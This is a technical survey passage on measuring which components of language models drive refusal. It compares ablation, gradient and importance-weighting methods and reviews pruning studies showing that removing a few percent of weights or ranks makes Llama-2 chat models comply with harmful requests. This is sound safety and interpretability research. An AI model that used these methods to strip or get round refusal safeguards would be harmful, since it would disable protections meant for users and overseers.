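Researchers could also choose prompts that the model refuses about half the time, where the derivative is much easier to measure. But the components that matter for borderline requests may differ from those that matter for clear-cut ones.

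In real networks, a component's effect passes through many nonlinear steps, which adds further errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with actual patching, measuring effects on the log probability of the correct next token. For the five most influential components in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on two tasks was about 20% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, it was 53%. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by gradient.

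Zhang and Wang also developed a correction that accounts for the curvature of the output. A single correction step lowered the two errors of about 20% to about 8%, but lowered the error on factual recall only from 53% to 50%. None of their tasks involved refusal or generated replies, so the errors for refusal could be larger or smaller. A derivative is better suited to choosing components for testing than to showing what happens without them.

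### Ablating and regenerating

The most direct test of a component is to remove it and let the model write again:

1. Sample N replies from the intact model and have the judge label them.
2. Switch off one component, sample N new replies to the same prompts, and label those.
3. Report the difference between the two refusal rates, with its standard error.
4. Restore the component and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.

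This uses no gradient approximation or saved text, but detecting small effects requires many rollouts. With N rollouts from each model, the variance of the difference is [J₁(1 − J₁) + J₀(1 − J₀)]/N, where J₁ and J₀ are the refusal rates with and without the component. If the rates are 98% and 95%, about 300 rollouts per model give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, half the true difference. An experiment of that size would measure a difference of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 600 rollouts per model. B's fall to 25% would be obvious with about ten rollouts per model.

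Testing 1,000 attention heads with 300 rollouts each takes 300,000 rollouts, or 30 million tokens if replies average 100 tokens. Around 20 heads with no effect would appear by chance to lower refusal by at least two standard errors, so any head that passes this threshold needs a second test on fresh rollouts.

Errors by the judge further increase the number of rollouts needed. If it mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of other replies, true refusal rates of 98% and 95% appear as 93.2% and 90.5%. The gap is slightly smaller and the noise is larger, so the number of rollouts needed per model rises from about 300 to 820. The judge also needs a separate label for garbled text. Otherwise, a component the model needs for writing coherent sentences will look like a refusal component.

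Comparing two models can take fewer samples if both use the same random numbers to generate their tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to pairs of models. It leaves each model's average score unchanged, but if the two models tend to succeed and fail together, the measured difference between them becomes less noisy. Comparing a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was practically zero for very different ones.

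Refusal experiments seem a good use for this technique because an ablated model is often nearly identical to the original. In the best case, where every reply that changes goes from refusal to compliance, distinguishing a 98% refusal rate from 95% takes about 130 pairs of rollouts instead of 300. The saving will probably be smaller for long replies, because once the two models sample different tokens, they continue from different prefixes and the shared noise no longer keeps their texts similar.

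Independent rollouts can show how often the altered model refuses. Rollouts paired by shared noise can also suggest which of the original refusals the altered model would not have made, although the answer depends on how the sampling software turns noise into tokens. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) draws a similar distinction between how new patients would fare under another treatment and how a particular past patient would have fared.

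Testing one component at a time fails mainly when components are redundant. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 4 if either of two components is on and −4 if both are off. Removing either one leaves the refusal rate at 98%, while removing both lowers it to 2%. Lowering either gate slightly changes nothing, so the derivative also misses both components. The six attention heads in the Llama-2 experiments may be redundant in this way, since the model kept refusing without them.

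*AtP* describes a way to test many components at once. The researcher switches off a random subset in each run, then compares the runs in which a given component was off with those in which it was on. Every run therefore provides evidence about every component. If each rollout switches off 5% of the components at random and the refusal rate stays near 98%, about 4,300 rollouts would be enough to detect a 3-point effect for all 1,000 heads. Testing the heads one at a time would take 300,000 rollouts.

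That assumption is generous, because switching off 50 heads may well damage the model. The estimate is also biased if the components interact. *AtP* tested the method on the log probabilities of Pythia models, not on generated replies, so using it for refusal rates is a proposal.

### The signed gradient on rollouts

The formula for dJ/dg leads to a much cheaper procedure:

1. Sample N replies from the intact model and have the judge label them.
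2. Feed each reply back through the same model and compute the derivative of its log probability with respect to every gate at once.
3. Multiply each derivative by the verdict minus a constant, called a baseline.
4. Average the results over the replies, keeping the signs.

Step 2 teacher-forces the model's own text, so the measurement is still on-policy. Scoring 1,000 heads this way needs no more rollouts than scoring one.

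No published work seems to use this estimator to score refusal components. Matryoshka attribution, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, comes close, since it learns its scores from a judge's ratings of text sampled from altered models.

The baseline does not change the average, because the mean signed score over all replies is zero, but it can change the noise greatly. Distinguishing A's derivative of 0.06 from zero at two standard errors takes about 6,500 rollouts without a baseline and about 190 with the refusal rate of 0.98 as the baseline.

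The same baseline makes the estimate for B worse. B's score is 0.1 on every refusal, so a few rollouts are enough without a baseline, but a baseline of 0.98 raises the number needed to about 190. The best baseline is 0.97 for A and 0.02 for B. A researcher can estimate a separate baseline for each component from the same rollouts with almost no extra computation.

Longer replies need more rollouts. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the variance of this kind of estimator often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables, which here are the tokens. Much of the added noise comes from tokens that no longer affect the verdict, such as those that determine which of two summaries a model offers after it has declined.

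The sampler's settings can also make the estimate wrong. At temperature zero, the model always writes the most likely token, so a small change in the gate usually changes nothing and the derivative of the actual refusal rate is zero. Some samplers discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, and a change in the gate can move a token across that cutoff. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* warns that the formula can fail when a parameter changes which outcomes are possible. In one of its examples, the true derivative is 1/2 and the estimator gives −1/2.

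Differences between software packages are a subtler problem. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that programs for generating text quickly and programs for computing gradients can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because the two programs may choose different ones.

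The rollouts are then slightly off-policy before anyone switches off a component. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) add in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting a reply to text and back can change its tokens, so researchers should save the original tokens.

Li and colleagues also measured how much such a gap can harm training. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles, using replies from a lower-precision copy of the model. Without a correction, accuracy after 40 steps was 26.4%, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. An attribution score does not feed into later measurements, so the errors should be smaller, but no one appears to have measured them for refusal.

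### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an altered model's refusal rate from replies the intact model has already written. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used it to estimate how the advertising system of the search engine Bing would have performed with different settings, without running the changed system. Applied to refusal components, which is again a proposal, the procedure would be:

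1. Sample N replies from the intact model and have the judge label them.
2. Switch off a component and compute, by teacher forcing, how likely the altered model would have been to write each reply.
3. Give each reply a weight w(y), equal to its probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the intact model.
4. Average w(y)R(y) over the replies to estimate the refusal rate without the component.

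There is no new text to generate or label. The estimate is unbiased if the intact model can write every reply the altered model can. But a reply that the altered model writes often and the intact model writes rarely has a huge weight, so a few replies can determine the result. Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction*, note that the variance can be infinite. A common alternative, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, is less noisy but slightly biased in small samples.

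The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines for language models as (Σw)²/Σw². It equals N when all N replies have the same weight and approaches 1 when one reply has nearly all the weight. As a share of N, it shrinks quickly as replies get longer, because each reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios.

Suppose the log of each ratio is normally distributed and independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that removing the component typically changes a token's probability by about 20%. Over 100 tokens, the variance of the log weight is 100 × 0.2² = 4, and the effective sample size is e⁻⁴ of the total, or about 2%. A thousand rollouts have an effective sample size of about 18. In general, according to *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the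 effective share is at most e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence between the two models' replies. Here D is 2, so the bound is 14%, well above the actual share of about 2%.

At an effective sample size of 2%, importance weighting also stops saving computation. Matching 300 replies from the altered model takes about 16,400 from the intact one, all of which must be processed again for each component. That is 55 times as many tokens as generating 300 new replies per component, although a model can process saved tokens in parallel and must generate new ones one at a time. The method suits short replies and weak components. In Li and colleagues' training runs, importance weighting failed on Qwen3-1.7B once the effective sample size fell below one half. With a spread of 0.2, this happens after about 17 tokens. A single estimate may tolerate a lower value, because its errors do not affect later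 training steps.

Reinforcement learning often avoids the product of ratios by treating each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that if the ratios are 1 + δₜ, with every δₜ small, their product is roughly 1 + Σδₜ. The signed gradient uses the same approximation for a small change in a gate. Switching a component off entirely is usually too large a change for the approximation to be accurate. For example, if 100 ratios are each 1.02, their product is about 7.2, but the approximation gives 3.

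More dangerously, the effective sample size can look perfect when the estimate is wrong. In the one-token example, removing B gives "Sure" a weight of about 38 and each refusal a weight of 0.25. "Sure" has a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 rollouts. All the weights are then equal, the effective sample size is 100 out of 100, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives a refusal rate of 100%, when the true rate is 25%.

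The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.25 here, so the rollouts cover only about a quarter of what the altered model would write. Bottou and colleagues build this check into their confidence intervals by setting the largest weights to zero and then allowing for every outcome the missing part could have. In this case, ignoring ordinary sampling error, the refusal rate could be anywhere between 25% and 100%.

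Their method also indicates which data to collect next. If most of the uncertainty comes from having too few samples, collecting more of the same kind will help. If it comes from poor coverage, the researcher has to collect different data, which for refusal means sampling from the altered model.

### Rescoring on the altered model's text

A loop modelled on DAgger would do this repeatedly, which could help with redundancy:

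1. Score all the components on the intact model's rollouts, using the signed gradient.
2. Switch off the component with the highest score, sample new replies from the altered model, and have the judge label them.
3. Score the remaining components on the new replies, with the first component still off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and report the scores and refusal rates from every round.

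The loop is only a proposal. If two components can each keep the log-odds at 4, both have a derivative of zero in the intact model. Once one is off, the other has a derivative of about 0.14, so rescoring would find it. The loop still needs a reason to switch off the first component, such as a high score on other prompts or a test of random subsets.

DAgger combines the data from all its rounds because the expert's labels stay correct. The judge's labels also stay correct here, since they depend only on the text, but the scores do not, because each set describes the model with particular components off. Averaging scores across rounds would mix different models. The result also depends on the order of removal, and removing a component that damages the model's writing can ruin every later round. Each round takes a modest amount of compute, with a few hundred short rollouts and one forward and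 one backward pass for each.

### Mixing reference tokens with the model's own

Scheduled sampling suggests a compromise between saved and generated text, which is also only a proposal for attribution:

1. Go through the reference response, keeping each token with probability q and otherwise replacing it with a token the model samples at that point.
2. After each mixed prefix, score the components on the next token of the original reference.
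3. Lower q in stages and see whether the ranking of the components changes.

This would test the components on prefixes the model might write, with much less work than judging complete replies. But Huszár's objection applies to step 2, where a component could score well for promoting "Sure cannot". Lowering q makes such mismatches more common, so a change in the ranking could come from the wrong targets rather than from more realistic prefixes.

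A safer version keeps the first k tokens of the reference, has the model write the rest, and has the judge label the whole reply. The score is then the derivative of the refusal rate given that opening, and the formula for dJ/dg applies unchanged to the tokens the model wrote. At k = 0 this is the ordinary signed gradient on rollouts. As k grows, the opening increasingly determines the judge's label, so J approaches 1 and the derivative approaches 0 for nearly every component.

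## Studies that score components on recorded responses

Several groups have looked for refusal components by scoring a model's weights on saved refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues developed a version that later studies reuse. They searched Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat for weights that matter when the model declines a harmful request but matter little for anything else. If only a few weights fit that description, this might explain why light fine-tuning can undo safety training. (The paper calls individual weights "neurons".)

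### How the scores work

Wei and colleagues used three scores, which they calculated on prompts paired with saved responses. The SNIP score comes from work on shrinking networks and estimates how much the loss would change if a weight w became zero. The loss L is the negative log probability of the saved response:

SNIP score = average of |w × dL/dw| over the saved pairs

The quantity w × dL/dw is, apart from its sign, the reference score from the previous section with the gate on a single weight. Because the absolute value is taken before averaging, a weight that only shifts the model between two ways of refusing can still score highly.

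The Wanda score is the absolute value of a weight times the norm of its input, which measures the input's strength across the saved tokens. A weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 10 scores 5, and a weight of 2 with an input norm of 1 scores 2. The score does not depend on the probability of the saved words. A weight with a high score contributes a lot to its layer's output while the model reads a refusal, but it does not necessarily make the model refuse.

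ActSVD scores directions instead of single weights. It collects a layer's outputs over the saved tokens and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of those outputs. Each direction corresponds to one simple piece of the weight matrix. Wei and colleagues call these pieces ranks and count 4,096 of them per matrix in the 7B model.

The SNIP loss covers only the tokens of the saved response, and Wanda and ActSVD use only the activations at those tokens' positions. This makes sense if the aim is to find the components that produce the refusal rather than those that process the request. But a model predicts the first token of its reply at the last position of the prompt, so Wanda and ActSVD miss the activations behind that prediction. SNIP does account for it, because its loss includes the probability of the first token.

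Many of the weights that score high on refusals also support language in general, so a high score alone does not show that a weight is specific to refusal. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six yes/no and multiple-choice benchmarks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing (about 0.38).

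They therefore scored the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and answers, called utility data. The set difference keeps the weights that rank near the top on the safety data but not on the utility data. The equivalent step for ranks is an orthogonal projection, which keeps only the part of the safety directions at right angles to the utility directions.

### The 3% and 2.5% results

Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights, selected by the set difference, raised the attack success rate on 100 test requests from zero to about 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing less than 2.5% of the ranks, selected by the projection, raised the attack success rate to 71% in ordinary use and left accuracy at 0.58. Wei and colleagues concluded that the parts of the model critical for safety are sparse and separable from the rest.

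Pruning weights reduces general ability more than the accuracy figures suggest. The pruned 7B models that failed to refuse more than 85% of the requests had accuracies of 0.51 or 0.52, which means they had lost about a third of their above-chance accuracy. Removing ranks caused less of this loss.

The estimated number of critical weights also depends on how the researchers count refusals. With less than 1% of the weights removed, the attack success rate was 6% to 21% in ordinary use. It was 84% to 89% in a harsher test, which drew five replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply complied. If the five replies were independent and equally likely to comply, a success rate of 89% would mean that each had about a 36% chance of complying. The harsher test also changed the prompt format, so repeated sampling probably explains only part of the difference.

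### Who wrote the responses

Wei and colleagues gave Llama2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and kept its refusals. The safety data for the 7B model is therefore the model's own text.

The scoring still differs from an on-policy measurement of the refusal rate. The collection has 7,220 pairs, about 17 per instruction, but each score uses a sample of 128. A random sample would cover about 110 instructions, most with a single reply, so differences in wording would have little chance to average out even if the scores kept their signs. Wei and colleagues also prune the network one block at a time and recompute the activations after each one. By the later blocks, the activation-based scores are computed by running a partly pruned model on refusals that the intact model generated.

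The 13B model seems to have been scored on refusals written by the 7B model. The paper describes only one collection of safety responses, which came from the 7B model. The code documentation, *alignment attribution code* (Wei, Huang and colleagues), lists the same dataset options for both models, and the data in one example is named "align_llama2-7b-chat". Neither source states this outright, but it is the most natural reading.

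If so, the borrowed text did no obvious harm. One pruned version of the 13B model, with between 1% and 3% of its weights removed, had an attack success rate of 98% in ordinary use. The highest rate Wei and colleagues list for the 7B model is 92%. The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in size and may differ in how easily they stop refusing. They also belong to the same family, so the 7B model's refusals are probably close to what the 13B model would have written, and text from an unrelated model would be a harder test.

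The two models did differ when Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. This slightly improved the 7B model's resistance to attacks. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores reduced resistance, although SNIP and ActSVD still gave a slight improvement on one type of attack. The difference could be due to the borrowed text or to model size.

### A possible confound in the set difference

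For the utility data, Wei and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. Llama 2 did not write these answers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, produced the original 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to the web page *Cleaned Alpaca Dataset*, the maintainers of the cleaned version replaced about 50,000 of the entries with GPT-4 data in April 2023.

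For the 7B model, the safety data consists of refusals in the model's own words, and the utility data consists of helpful answers in another model's words, so the set difference reflects both the kind of response and which model wrote it. A weight that supports a phrase Llama2-7B-chat uses in all its replies, not only refusals, would score high on the saved refusals, which contain the phrase, and low on the GPT answers, which do not. The subtraction would therefore leave it on the list of safety weights. There is separate evidence that models process their own text differently from other text, which could add to the effect.

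This confound is an inference from how Wei and colleagues built the datasets, and nobody seems to have measured it. The 13B results suggest that it doesn't fully explain the findings. If the 13B model was scored on the 7B model's refusals, neither dataset contained its own text, and the set difference still found weights whose removal stopped it refusing. But the 7B model's text is presumably closer than GPT's to what the 13B model would write, so a weaker version of the confound could remain.

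A researcher could easily test this directly by having Llama2-7B-chat answer the Alpaca instructions and repeating the subtraction with those answers as the utility data. Weights that then drop off the list may support style rather than refusal. The reverse test would keep the GPT answers and replace the Llama refusals with refusals by a GPT model.

The same doubt applies to Wei and colleagues' secondary finding that the top safety weights and the top utility weights overlap less in the feed-forward (MLP) layers than in the attention layers. They suggest that the feed-forward layers separate the two behaviours more, but the lower overlap may also reflect differences between Llama's prose and GPT's.

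### Whole refusals and opening words

Wei and colleagues prepared two versions of the safety data, one with the entire reply and one with only the "judgement segment", an opening such as "I am sorry". With the set difference, the two versions gave similar trade-offs between refusal and accuracy in the 7B model. They conclude that the openings alone are as effective as full responses for identifying safety-critical weights.

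This is some evidence that the explanation after the opening does not distort the scores. However, the comparison covers only how the pruned models behave. The paper does not report how many weights the two lists share, and two rather different lists could have the same effect if refusal depends on many weights working together.

The versions did differ at the other end of the ranking. When Wei and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring weights, the short version changed the model's resistance to attacks more than the full version did. One plausible reason is that a long reply contains a lot of ordinary explanatory English, so a weight can avoid a low score by helping with grammar. With an opening of only a few words, the weight has to help with the opening itself.

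### Checking the lists by free generation

Wei and colleagues chose weights by scoring them on fixed text, then had the pruned model write its own replies to instructions they had kept out of the scoring. This test is the best argument for the approach, because removing irrelevant weights would have left refusal largely intact. The set difference also beat an alternative that ranks attention heads by how well their activations distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. About half of the heads made this distinction with more than 95% accuracy, yet removing the top-ranked heads gave a lower attack success rate than the set difference did at the same level of general ability.

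Wei and colleagues also used free generation to help choose the list. They tried many combinations of cut-offs for the safety and utility rankings and reported those with the best balance between attack success and accuracy. The headline figure of 3% therefore depends on free generation as well as recorded text. Since they describe only one set of 100 test instructions, the best combinations may also look slightly better than they would on new instructions.

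Wei and colleagues detect refusals by matching phrases, so an incoherent reply counts as a successful attack. They acknowledge that removing important weights can stop a model from writing grammatically. The accuracy benchmarks can detect severe damage, but answering multiple-choice questions is easier than writing a coherent paragraph.

More importantly, removing a list as a group cannot show that every weight on it matters. If only a third of the weights supported refusal and the rest supported Llama's style, the attack success rate would look the same. Removing the group also cannot show that the list is complete. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which extends SNIP to whole neurons and also subtracts a utility list based on Alpaca, calls its result "an intervention-oriented priority set rather than an exhaustive account".

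A freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that their list of safety weights is incomplete. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and then fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless Alpaca examples, which normally weakens refusal. In the two larger runs, the attack success rates stayed at 91% and 94% even with nearly half of all the weights frozen. In the smallest run, freezing lowered the rate from 53% to 34%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Alternatively, refusal may already have depended partly on weights outside the frozen set.

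In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied whether the list is unique. They argue that a real safety region should satisfy three conditions: changing it should change the model's safety, the change should leave the model's other abilities intact, and different safety datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier work had tested the first two conditions to some extent but not the third.

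SNIP and Wanda each produced a list of top-scoring weights for each of ten datasets. For each method, the overlap is the number of weights on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 0.29 to 0.42 with SNIP and 0.57 to 0.72 with Wanda, depending on the cut-off. Removing the utility weights from the lists lowered it to 0.17 to 0.24 with SNIP and 0.27 to 0.35 with Wanda.

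This measure is strict because a weight missing from just one list doesn't count. Random lists would have almost nothing in common, so the methods clearly find something stable, but much of each list depends on the data. Li and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' short refusals for one dataset and question-and-answer pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF-QA collection for the other nine. The requests and the response text changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text's source from that of the requests' topics.

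### Whose text later studies use

Scoring on recorded text remained common in 2025 and 2026, and later authors have usually moved further from the model's own output. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, apply SNIP and Wanda, with the prompt masked, to six models that process both images and text. They aim to repair models that became less safe when developers pruned them to save memory. For the scored refusals, they use the recorded responses in the VLGuard dataset. These responses are the same for all six models, so they are not the models' own text.

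Pruning Qwen2.5-VL with Wanda raised its average attack success rate from 1.9% to 14.5%. Restoring about two in every million of the pruned weights partly reversed this increase, lowering the rate to 11.0%. Refusals from another source can therefore be used to find weights that affect what a model writes, although the experiment does not show whether using the model's own refusals would have found better ones.

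Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for neurons that support refusal in several languages. They start from 802 English jailbreak prompts, each with a "model-generated" refusal from earlier datasets, and translate the material into the other languages. They do not name the model that wrote the refusals. They use the same material for Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, so at least one of these models did not write the English refusals, and the translated refusals are in a translator's words. They score each neuron by how much the model's output representation changes when they switch it off. It is not clear whether they computed this score on the prompt alone or on the response as well, so who wrote the refusals may matter less here than it does for SNIP.

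Switching off the neurons on the list raised the average attack success rate for Qwen3-8B on one benchmark from 15.6% to 41.5%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 15.4%. In English, about 95% of the neurons that ranked highest on harmless material also ranked highest on the jailbreak material. The safety neurons are the few percent that remain after subtracting this overlap. But with a list that short, even a small systematic difference between the two collections, such as who wrote them, could change much of it.

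In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu make more limited use of text. They collected more than 100 openings typical of refusals and more than 100 typical of compliance, and built two reference distributions over next tokens from them. A component's score depends on how it moves the model's first generated token towards one distribution or the other. The researchers supply the openings, although the probabilities come from the model. As in SNIP, the method takes absolute values before averaging.

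Kasliwal and colleagues then trained the high-scoring components in six models to make the models refuse more harmful requests. As a control, they trained the lowest-scoring components instead. In Gemma-3-4B, the control produced more refusals of harmful requests than training the high-scoring components did in four of five categories, including crime (91.0% compared with 88.2%). However, the control also led the model to refuse 12.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.2% when the high-scoring components were trained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the control produced fewer refusals of harmful requests in every category except crime. A change in the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the right components were identified, unless researchers also measure how the model treats harmless requests. Kasliwal and colleagues warn that redundant pathways may remain outside the components they found.

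### A score based on sampled replies

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, take a different approach. They sample replies to harmful prompts from the model under study and have a judge model estimate the probability S that each reply is safe. The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a weight is

ESI = |σ × dS/dw|

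where S is now the average over the sampled replies and σ is a standard deviation that stands for how much the weight is likely to change. Sampled words do not have a gradient, so Qi and colleagues replace each one with a weighted mixture of words that the judge can still process. Unlike SNIP, ESI takes the average before the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel.

They tested the score by adding random noise to the top-ranked weights and measuring the attack success rate on new prompts. The table gives the results, in percent, on the HarmBench benchmark with noise on 1% of the weights.

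| Model | No noise | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-it | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B-it | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-it | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

SNIP and Wanda found weights that matter in all three chat models, but ESI found weights that mattered more. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-14B-base, which has had no safety training and where SNIP and Wanda did barely better than chance. If Qi and colleagues ran these two methods on recorded refusals, as Wei and colleagues did, a likely reason is that the base model seldom writes refusals of that kind, so scores computed on them reveal little about its own behaviour.

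The source of the text may not explain all of ESI's advantage over SNIP. ESI also differs from SNIP in its target, in the factor σ, and in the order of averaging and taking absolute values, and any of these could account for the gap. Running SNIP on the same sampled replies would show how much of the gap comes from the text.

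## Experiments that change the text source or the token position

The comparison between ESI and SNIP changed more than the text. To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher has to apply one method twice to the same prompts and change only who wrote the responses. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in an appendix. The experiment measured how harmful the replies were, not whether the model refused, but no published experiment on refusal itself seems to come closer.

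### Scoring neurons by how much safety training changes them

Chen and colleagues started from three base models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which can continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. They trained each model on conversations between users and chatbots, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained it to prefer harmless replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. This gave them Base, SFT and DPO versions of each model.

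The training adjusted one multiplier per neuron and left the original weights alone. A neuron therefore keeps the same role in all three versions, and its activity in one can be compared directly with its activity in another. The method, generation-time activation contrasting, has four steps:

1. The SFT model replies to 200 prompts from a dataset in which people try to provoke harmful answers.
2. The researchers feed each prompt and reply back through the SFT model and record every neuron's activation, from the last token of the prompt to the second-to-last token of the reply. These are the positions at which the model predicts the reply.
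3. They feed the same text through the DPO model and record the same positions.
4. They compute a change score for each neuron and rank the neurons by it.

The score is the root mean square of the difference in activation:

change score = √( Σ (a₁ − a₂)² / N )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the two models at one position, and the sum runs over all N positions in all the replies, about 40,000. If a neuron's activation differs by 0.3 at one position and by −0.1 at another, its score over the two is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2), or about 0.22. The score discards signs, as SNIP does. It also doesn't measure effects on the output, so a neuron whose activation changes a lot scores high even if the change has no effect on the next token.

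Both models process the SFT model's replies, which are on-policy for the SFT model and off-policy for the DPO model. Using the DPO model's replies would reverse this. Either way, one model processes text it did not generate, because the method compares the two models' activations after the same prefix by subtracting one from the other. Chen and colleagues call this an approximation and report that the method still works.

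The choice of text can still affect the ranking. A neuron that stays inactive in both models throughout a text scores zero on that text, however much training changed its multiplier. The method will therefore miss a neuron that is active only in kinds of replies the text does not contain.

### Restoring safety with about 5% of the neurons

To test the top-ranked neurons, Chen and colleagues copied their activations from the DPO model into a less safe version while that version wrote. They call this dynamic activation patching, and it repeats three steps for every token:

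1. Run the DPO model on the prompt and everything written so far, and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the SFT or Base model on the same text, replacing the activations of those neurons with the saved values.
3. Add the predicted token to the text.

The patched model writes all the text, so the test is on-policy for that model. The DPO model is like the teacher in on-policy distillation because it supplies values for prefixes that another model wrote.

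A separate reward model gave each reply a cost score, with lower scores for safer replies. For example, the SFT version of Llama2-7B scored 23.4 for a list of pranks to play on a senile person and −19.6 for a refusal to help steal an ambulance.

The main experiments patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, or 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful questions, this lowered the average cost of the SFT version of Llama2-7B from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the DPO model's −11.8. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no visible effect. Groups of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking had progressively smaller effects, so the change score is informative about which neurons matter.

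Chen and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. The figure seems to be a ratio of cost scores. For Gemma-7B, for example, the patched score of −12.6 is 93% of the DPO model's −13.6, but the unpatched SFT model's −8.2 would already count as 60%. Patching recovered 102% of the improvement from SFT to DPO for Llama2-7B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 81% for Gemma-7B. On three other benchmarks the share ranged from 67% to 104%, which is still a large effect for so few neurons.

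The revised paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. It renames the method "inference-time activation contrasting" and still reports the main figures of about 5% of neurons and over 90% of safety performance.

These neurons are not specific to refusing. The top ones promote tokens with no evident link to safety, including words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and an equivalent list for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied the activations of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained Llama2-7B into the safety-trained one, the cost score rose by 9.7 points. The same neurons can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on their activations.

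*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that neurons associated with toxic output accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in four models, with the rest spread over many other neurons. This fits the odd tokens on the safety list. A search for neurons with an obviously relevant meaning would miss most of the training's effect.

### Neurons from the model's own text and from another's

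The main experiments always compared SFT with DPO on the SFT model's replies. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues varied both the pair of models and which model's replies they used, then patched the resulting 20,000 neurons into Base and SFT as before. The table gives the cost scores for Llama2-7B on four benchmarks, with their average added.

| Models compared | Text from | Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs | Average |
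|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | SFT | Base | −7.16 | −5.46 | −4.73 | −8.28 | −6.41 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | Base | −7.89 | −6.96 | −3.92 | −8.57 | −6.84 |
| Base and DPO | Base | Base | −10.41 | −9.51 | −7.38 | −9.11 | −9.10 |
| Base and DPO | DPO | Base | −9.15 | −7.71 | −3.00 | −8.39 | −7.06 |
| SFT and DPO | SFT | SFT | −12.02 | −12.24 | −7.96 | −7.56 | −9.95 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | SFT | −11.80 | −11.88 | −7.87 | −7.29 | −9.71 |
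| Base and DPO | Base | SFT | −10.29 | −10.90 | −5.36 | −5.13 | −7.92 |
| Base and DPO | DPO | SFT | −10.56 | −11.11 | −7.26 | −6.44 | −8.84 |

Without patching, the average is 4.3 for Base, 0.9 for SFT and −11.3 for DPO, so patching with every list in the table made Base and SFT much safer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of models and text "does not fundamentally affect the method's effectiveness". They base this on the Llama2-7B scores and on BeaverTails plots for all three model families. They add that comparing the patched model with DPO on the patched model's own text works best, which they call intuitive.

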